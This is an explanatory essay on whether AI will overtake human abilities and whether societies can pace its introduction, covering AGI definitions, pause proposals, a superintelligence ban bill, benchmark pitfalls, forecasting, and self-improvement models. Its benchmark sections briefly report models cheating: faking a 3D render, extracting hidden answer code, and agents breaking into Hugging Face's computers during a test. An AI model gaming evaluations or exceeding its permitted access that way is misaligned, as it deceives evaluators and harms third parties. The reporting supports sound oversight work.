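# Will AI Overtake Human Capabilities, and Can Societies Plan Its Introduction?

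## What overtaking and integration mean, and who disagrees

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data how to do a task, whereas an ordinary program follows written instructions. For a long time each system was narrow, built for a single task such as playing Go or recognising faces. The leading systems of the 2020s are general-purpose models, which write prose, program computers, solve mathematical problems and answer questions in most subjects. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable of these, known as frontier models. All three set out to build AI that matches human ability in every area, and some of their leaders expect it to go well beyond that.

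That aim raises the questions of whether and when AI will overtake people, and whether societies can plan its introduction. Planned integration means introducing AI at a pace and in an order that gives safeguards, institutions and workers time to adjust. Rapid deployment means releasing and using systems as soon as they work and sell, and adjusting afterwards.

### What counts as overtaking

People who disagree about when AI will overtake humans often turn out to mean different things by it.

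In the weakest sense, AI overtakes humans when it outperforms them at a single task. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) lists chess, Go, poker and drone racing as contests in which machines already beat everyone. But a Go program that defeats every champion cannot write a letter, so a labour ministry needs to do very little about overtaking of this kind.

A stronger sense of overtaking concerns paid work. OpenAI's charter sets the bar at highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An employer compares the machine's output and cost with a worker's output and wage, so a machine that is good enough and much cheaper can displace people without matching the best of them. Conversely, a model can pass every written examination in a profession and still fail at the parts of the job that no examination covers.

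The strongest sense covers all cognitive work. This is roughly what most writers mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, objects that "human-level" is too vague to be useful because it leaves unclear which humans and which tasks are meant. He prefers to define AGI as the combination of three properties, each at or above the level of the most capable people: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system with only two of them may be very useful, but it cannot fully replace a person. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind instead graded AGI by the share of skilled adults that a system outperforms over a wide range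 of non-physical tasks. Their "competent" grade begins at half of those adults, and their "superhuman" grade requires all of them. They gave that year's ChatGPT the lowest grade, "emerging", which is about level with an unskilled person.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence, the level beyond AGI, in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The usual account is that AI would get from AGI to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. This process can be partial, with AI doing varying amounts of the work under human direction, or full, with no human taking part. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that AI was already contributing more and more to its own improvement.

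These definitions have begun to matter in law. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence in the United States, with prison terms of up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition lacks Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" and "virtually all", which makes it closer to a definition of AGI, and a prosecutor might argue that it covers models already on sale. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however its performance compares with that of people.

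### Development, release and adoption

"Slowing AI down" is ambiguous too, because it could mean slowing any of three stages: development (training a more capable model), release (making it available to others) or adoption (people and organisations putting it to use).

OpenAI's GPT-4 went through all three. OpenAI says it finished training the model in August 2022. It released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, at first to paying subscribers of its chatbot ChatGPT and to software developers on a waiting list. Other companies then made their own decisions about adoption. The language-teaching company Duolingo built GPT-4 into a paid product at once, while Samsung told its staff in May 2023 to stop using ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices, after employees had pasted confidential code into them.

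Development, release and adoption can each slow down while the others continue. OpenAI held back a finished model for about seven months, mostly to test and adjust it. Samsung slowed its own adoption of tools that anyone could still buy. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published eight days after GPT-4's release, proposed slowing only development, by having laboratories stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the organisers did not mean to stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market, so Duolingo, for example, could have kept its product throughout the pause.

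A planner therefore has to know which stage a given measure affects. If a company delays releasing a model but uses it internally to help build the next one, the delay protects the public from that model but does little to slow development. A pause in training slows development while adoption continues, which gives institutions time to catch up with existing models. The letter proposed such a period, a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the benefits of current systems and adapt to them. Release is also harder to undo than the other two stages. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall the copies of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

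### From Good's machine to a bill in Congress

People have expected machines to surpass them for about as long as electronic computers have existed. In 1951, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, thought that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that we should expect them to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, proposed how this could happen.

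In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most writers date it to 1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument also needs the premise that each round of improvement yields enough to make the next possible, and much of the later dispute about speed is about that premise.

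Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. This was a Cold War judgement from someone who thought people were failing to manage the problems they had. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that later writers often leave this condition out of the quotation. Good also partly foresaw the integration problem. In a 1962 chapter he predicted that intelligent machines would have to offer political and economic advice to make up for the trouble their own existence caused, including unemployment. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good suspected that "survival" in the paper's opening sentence should read "extinction".

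In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that people probably can't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. But they can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed a strategy he called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. For example, vaccines should come before engineered pathogens. The idea became popular among people who study catastrophic risk, and Bostrom applied it to AI at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Readers of that book may be surprised that in 2002 he listed superintelligence among the technologies to hasten. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers at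 some point anyway, and that having it early would help with the other risks.

Bostrom limited his doubts about bans to technologies "that do not rely on rare materials or large manufacturing plants". Frontier AI relies on specialised chips, and Aguirre bases his case for a halt on this dependence. He argues that because only a handful of companies make the chips, governments could count the chips, cap the computation that any one model uses and check that developers comply. If he is right, Bostrom's doubts do not apply to AI.

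The open letter of March 2023 was far more specific than anything Good or Bostrom had asked for, and much of what its signatories proposed amounts to planned integration, though they did not use that term. They wanted the six-month pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also wanted governments to create new regulators, track large pools of computing power, establish liability for harm, fund safety research, and build institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption.

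More than 30,000 people signed the letter, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thought six months was far too little, and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru thought the letter distracted from harms AI was already causing. No laboratory paused. The companies kept investing in larger models, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. But observers credited the letter with making governments treat AI more urgently, and two months after it appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

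The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence instead of a six-month pause. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers would do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. It would apply to one far-off level of ability rather than to any model above a certain size, so a great deal of AI development below that level could continue. Russell said that this was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. Tens of thousands of people have signed, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

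The institute published a poll of Americans alongside it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed on the basis of the 5% figure that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That goes too far, since someone can want both regulation and a race, so the 64% is the better figure to use. The poll also comes from an organisation that has taken a side in the argument.

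Sanders and Casar brought the demand to Congress eleven months later. Besides the ban, their bill would pause advanced development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and then require federal approval before anyone deployed an advanced system. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders' office cited recent incidents in which AI systems under test had broken into outside computers to justify the bill. Some current employees of AI companies endorsed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that its chances in a Republican-controlled Congress were poor from the start.

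### Five positions

There are five main positions in this dispute, and some people hold more than one because the positions answer different questions. Three are about what ought to happen, one is mainly about how fast AI will change things, and one is a prediction of an outcome that its holders may well dislike.

Aguirre, Bengio, Hinton and Russell want to stop developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe, and Sanders and Casar have put this view into a bill. Most of them want to keep building AI tools for medicine, science and education in the meantime.

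Others would continue developing AI, but at a limited pace and with a plan. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed. Both also want more government oversight, and the Los Angeles Times notes that this puts them at odds with President Trump.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology. They compare it with electricity and expect its effects to spread over decades because organisations change slowly. They also see superintelligence as a poor basis for policy.

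The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sees delay as the danger. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) argues that slowing AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented, and that people become better off mainly through growth from new technology. In their early work, Good and Bostrom also wanted superintelligence soon, but chiefly as protection against other dangers.

Finally, some expect rapid deployment whatever anyone prefers, because a company or country that holds back will lose to one that does not. Good eventually took this view. In his 1998 note, he wrote that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he called humans lemmings. Aguirre rejects that conclusion but takes the pressure behind it seriously. He traces it to states that fear a rival's military advantage and to companies that hope to capture a share of the world's $100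 trillion annual output.

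## How to judge whether AI has overtaken people at a task

Whether AI has overtaken people at a task depends on how evaluators define the task, which people they compare the AI with, what success rate they require, what cost and tools they allow, and whether the AI works alone. Changing one of these choices can reverse the conclusion, but announcements tend to give one number and leave most of them out.

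### Six choices behind one score

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that score and also reports 62.7% for the same model and test. The two runs used different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, which determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use.

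Players are given small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells, with no instructions, and must work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games need no language or outside knowledge, so they test how efficiently a player learns something new. In March 2026 the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Astra's result is therefore a large advance, but at a narrow task. The games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it declined to call Astra AGI.

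The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people finished each one. About ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation dropped those that fewer than two finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which range from 2 successes in 14 attempts to 10 in 10. In total, 145 of the 342 attempts succeeded, or about 42%, and the private games on which Astra got its scores are harder. The typical person therefore fails more often than not. A forum critic, momom2, objected in *momom2's shortform* that the foundation's paper doesn't report how an average person would score. Without that number, nobody can tell whether 62.7% is above or below the ordinary human level, though 99.9% is clearly above it.

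The success rate is also unusual because it combines finishing a level with finishing it efficiently. If the median person who completes a level needs *h* actions and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. A model that finished every level with a quarter more actions than people would score only 64%, close to Astra's lower score. But Astra probably lost its points on games it never worked out, since ARC Prize observed that frontier models usually play about as efficiently as a person once they have worked out a game.

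People are still much cheaper than AI at these games. The 62.7% run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each success. It also calculated that the electricity equivalent of a player's brain activity costs less than a tenth of a cent per game, but an employer has to pay the wage.

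The two scores differ because of the choice of tools. In the foundation's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The harness that produced 99.9% also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI had already argued for them in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its view has some merit, since human players also remember their earlier thoughts without writing them down. But a fair comparison between models must use the same harness for both. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard harness. Astra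 scored 62.7% in that harness.

Finally, nobody helped Astra during the games, but people can help an AI beforehand by building a good strategy into its harness. Researchers at Duke University designed a harness using three of the games. When the foundation tested it on others, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation attributes such gains partly to the designers' intelligence and leaves scores obtained this way off its official leaderboard.

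### Where AI leads

Mathematics is the clearest case. When the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports a score of 98%, which agrees with a result of 97.6% on Epoch's corrected set of 43 problems. Astra later solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved.

These problems already have known answers, so open problems are a harder test. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that people used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems between September and November 2026. In September OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In October it announced a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released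 a proof of the hypothesis itself, which he had developed with an internal version of the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how prime numbers are distributed.

Alpöge published his proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. No person could read that much, so to know who has checked the proof, we need to know who ran which programs. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement from the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics. They ran several independently written checkers and, a day after the release, certified that the statement and the proof were correct.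 Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* adds that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

A Lean check can still mislead if the author assumed something extra, left a step unproved, or proved a statement that differs from the one in the title, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains. The verifiers looked for all three problems. The third is also less of a concern than usual because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year earlier, so the definition did not depend on Alpöge or Claude. The joint certificate covers only the original hypothesis, not the more general version that Alpöge also claims.

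The theorem is very probably true, but mathematicians have not yet absorbed the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, no human fully understands it. Alpöge says he doesn't understand all of it himself, and the mathematician Brian Conrad criticised him for releasing it before he did, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, has not decided whether to pay. It requires a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance. Mathematicians are also examining a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI.

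The proof does not show that AI alone has overtaken mathematicians, because Alpöge steered the work towards particular approaches for about six weeks. He says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and this may well be right, but Lean cannot check who had which idea. Alpöge is also an Anthropic employee, and his account came in the week of the company's stock market debut. The proof does firmly establish that a mathematician with this AI did something that no mathematician had completed without it. This may not carry over to other kinds of work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that such models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics suits current models because a program can check exactly whether their answers are right.

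Persuasion has no such check, and AI leads there too, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy, had them chat by text with an AI or a human persuader, and asked again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In the same study, professional fundraisers increased the average donation from a £1 bonus by 7 pence, while AI increased it by 21 pence.

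Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed. It had been writing almost 300 words per reply with practically no delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, the AI only tied with the debaters, who had by then spent another eight hours training against it. Its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can make, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. A campaign manager would have no reason to impose these limits, so the AI wins for practical purposes, but the result is a draw if the question is whether it argues better word for word.

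Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. Everyone in the study typed to a stranger, and the researchers caution that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people tested.

### Where people still lead, or the evidence is weak

Complete paid projects are much harder for AI than exam questions. The Remote Labor Index, built by Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, consists of 240 real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Scale AI says the median job is about 11.5 hours of professional work worth $200. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system met this standard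 on 2.5% of projects. By the following summer, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The share of projects that met the standard rose sixfold in under a year, but five in six still fell below it. The centre allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If it spent the full amount each time, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than four times the median price of a job, not including the cost of sorting the good work from the bad.

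Results can differ greatly depending on the tasks tested. OpenAI's GDPval also compares AI with professionals, but on well-specified assignments that mostly end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its model GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. The same model automated 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests are meant to measure economically valuable work, so a planner has to judge which is closer to the jobs in question.

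In research, too, AI can complete the steps without producing something worthwhile. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The AI did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both of its results. Two cases are weak evidence about AI research in general, but these judges knew the questions better than anyone else would have.

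Laboratory work also requires manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory procedures, either with AI models or with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core procedures, a difference that could easily be chance. The result gives reason to doubt that a model's knowledge of biology turns a beginner into a competent technician. However, so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and because it used models from mid-2025, it can't establish how much current models would help.

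This test at least used real equipment. FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index all take place on a computer, so even perfect scores would be no evidence that a machine can nurse a patient or repair a boiler.

### What a 50% success rate is worth

The nonprofit METR compares very different tasks by how long they take skilled people. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has an AI model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons measure how long a task takes a person, and the AI may finish much sooner.

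The 50% figure gets most of the attention, and it has been doubling every few months. But few employers would keep an assistant who failed half the time. What they need to know is how far the horizon shrinks when they ask for more reliability. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in 2025, in which the AI is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, much as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay at every moment. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then

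2^(−*t*/*T*).

Setting this equal to 0.8 gives *t* = *T* × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 *T*.

On its original set of tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. Ord's model therefore predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

This is a large difference for someone relying on the system. On a 27-minute task, Ord's model predicts failure about one time in sixteen, but the measured rate was one in five. At 93 minutes, where Ord's model predicts 80% success, a curve of METR's type drawn through the two measured horizons gives about 66%. The estimates are noisy, since METR's 95% range for the 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty. At the bottom of that range, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, fairly close to the measured 27.

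If the gap is real, length is only part of what makes a task hard for the AI. Suppose a job of four and a half hours consists of ten 27-minute pieces, each with an independent 80% chance of success. All ten would succeed only 11% of the time, yet Opus 4.5 finished tasks of about that length roughly half the time. It probably handles some kinds of task well at almost any length and fails at others even when they are short. Users should therefore try the system on a sample of their own work, because they can't tell from the headline horizon which kind they have. They also need to decide who will check the output. An 80% success rate may be fine for a programmer who tests everything, but useless for a hospital that wants to leave the system unattended. Even on Ord's more favourable assumption, the 99% horizon of Opus 4.5 would be only about four minutes.

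Judging AI by the length of the tasks it can complete may not work at all outside software. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. Models finished some work that would take a person hours in minutes, but failed at short jobs such as transcribing music.

### Ways a test can mislead

Some tests contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI programming, requires models to fix 500 real faults in software. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole test, had checks that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath.

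OpenAI's audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the SWE-bench problems in training. Such leaks inflate scores and are hard for outsiders to prove. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a case from an earlier version of the test, which presents coloured grids to the model as numbers. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the right colour for each number, although its instructions had not mentioned colours. The foundation concluded that the model's training had included a lot of material from the test. It now keeps most of its games private and deliberately makes them different from the public ones.

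Models also cheat. One project on the Remote Labor Index called for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, untextured model and an attractive picture from an image generator. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice that the picture wasn't made from the model. In a far more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents were being tested on their hacking skills when they broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

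Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers are tempted to have an AI grade the work instead. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. On two newer models, its estimates of their success rates were two to three times too high, although it mostly ranked the models in the right order. The centre's explanation is that a judge has to operate the professional software used to do the work, which is one of the things current AI does worst.

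Developers can also change scores after publishing them. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of Astra and found five altered figures. The figure for how often the model made things up went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The article quotes Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI, who said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch and suggested that developers say what changed when they revise one.

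There are also too few long tasks to test the most capable models on. A task that takes a skilled person a week is expensive to write and time, and METR has few of them. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

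## How to estimate the time left to prepare

To plan the introduction of AI, planners need a rough estimate of when it will be able to do the work in question. They can extend a measured trend, model how much AI speeds up its own development, or ask people for forecasts. Dates produced by these methods range from 2027 to beyond 2050, partly because they often refer to different events.

### Extending a trend

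METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model completes half the time, has grown exponentially for years, which makes it easy to extrapolate. If the horizon is now *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, it will reach a length *H* in

*d* × log₂(*H*/*H*₀) months.

In the spring of 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, so a time horizon of one working month was at most about 3.4 doublings away.

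People disagree about how long 3.4 doublings will take. METR's January 2026 analysis, *Time Horizon 1.1*, estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and Anthropic each estimate about four months. METR's original analysis, of models from 2019 to early 2025, estimated about seven months.

The table counts from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview. It also includes a calculation for 80% success, which starts from a horizon of about four hours. That figure comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where the technology writer Ramez Naam reads it off METR's chart for the same model.

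| Doubling time | A working month at 50% success | A working month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (early 2027) | 16 months (mid-2027) |
| About 4 months | 14 months (spring 2027) | 22 months (around the end of 2027) |
| About 7 months | 24 months (spring 2028) | 38 months (spring 2029) |

Four months is probably the best of these doubling times. The 89-day figure comes from a short run of models, and METR's March 2026 correction to its method cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. The seven-month figure gives a lot of weight to the years before developers trained models to reason at length.

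The Epoch Capabilities Index also suggests a doubling time of about four months. Epoch AI builds the index from many benchmarks, estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models that never took the same test. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. This evidence is only partly independent, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

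The starting figure of 16 hours is also unreliable because it is only a lower bound. If the true horizon was 32 hours, every date in the middle column comes one doubling earlier, or three to seven months. METR (2026) made its next attempt in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR concluded that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

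METR tried to fix some of this in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A horizon measured on software that a program can check may therefore be a poor guide for planners to jobs that consist mostly of deciding what is worth doing.

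### The trend in real work

Naam argues that the extrapolations are wrong even for software and AI research. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI, he calculates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons that people infer from the Epoch index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

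Part of this gap comes from how METR times tasks. It uses skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would leave a gap of three to four times, or about two doublings. Even the whole gap, a little over five doublings, would delay a given level of ability by less than two years if each doubling took four months. Naam therefore puts more weight on his other claim, that the horizon is growing much more slowly in real work.

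OpenAI's figures only partly support him on this. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting curves of METR's type to these figures gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months, and an 80% horizon that rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on four rounded percentages, and OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Still, the figures suggest that the agents are getting much better at long tasks while still failing at a persistent share of short ones.

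An organisation whose staff check the AI's work should therefore plan by the fast trend at 50%, while one that wants to leave the AI unattended may have much longer to prepare.

### Modelling AI that improves AI

Progress can also outpace the trend if AI does enough of the research to speed up its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when this would make progress accelerate without additional people or chips.

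Their model starts from algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which measures how little computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. If a new method halves the computing needed, *A* doubles. Write *Ȧ* for the rate at which researchers improve it, and *C* for the capability of the AI that helps them. The model links these by elasticities. The elasticity ε(*Y*, *X*) is the percentage by which *Y* changes when *X* rises by 1%. Acceleration is self-sustaining when

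ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1.

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on the rate of new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The second term is the new feedback loop, in which better methods make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better methods. If the first term were 0.6, the loop would have to contribute more than 0.4 for the sum to exceed 1. When the sum is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate. When it is below 1, growth slows unless developers keep adding people or computing power.

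I. J. Good's intelligence explosion therefore needs a sum above 1, which a machine able to design better machines does not guarantee.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the condition holds if one more point on the Epoch index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, so the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though the return seems to be rising. The inputs are very uncertain. Published estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range from about 3 to 10 times a year, and there is no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI for their own research.

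Even if the sum passes 1, it may not stay there. AI may speed up coding while human judgement, scarce chips for experiments, or data still limit research. Some improvements also have a natural ceiling. If software uses 50% of a chip's capacity, it can improve at most twofold. Progress could then come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might improve quickly at the optimisation problems involved in building AI without getting much better at other work in the economy. In that case, a labour ministry might have considerably longer to prepare than a safety regulator.

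Rapid progress alone is poor evidence that AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement like the spread of a disease, with a reproduction number that exceeds 1 when each improvement leads to a greater amount of further improvement. In this model, progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and the number can be above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

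Claims about individual productivity also need care. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. According to The Decoder, the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that each researcher would be √8, or about 2.8, times as productive if the code were as good as before, coding used to take half their time, and nothing else got faster.

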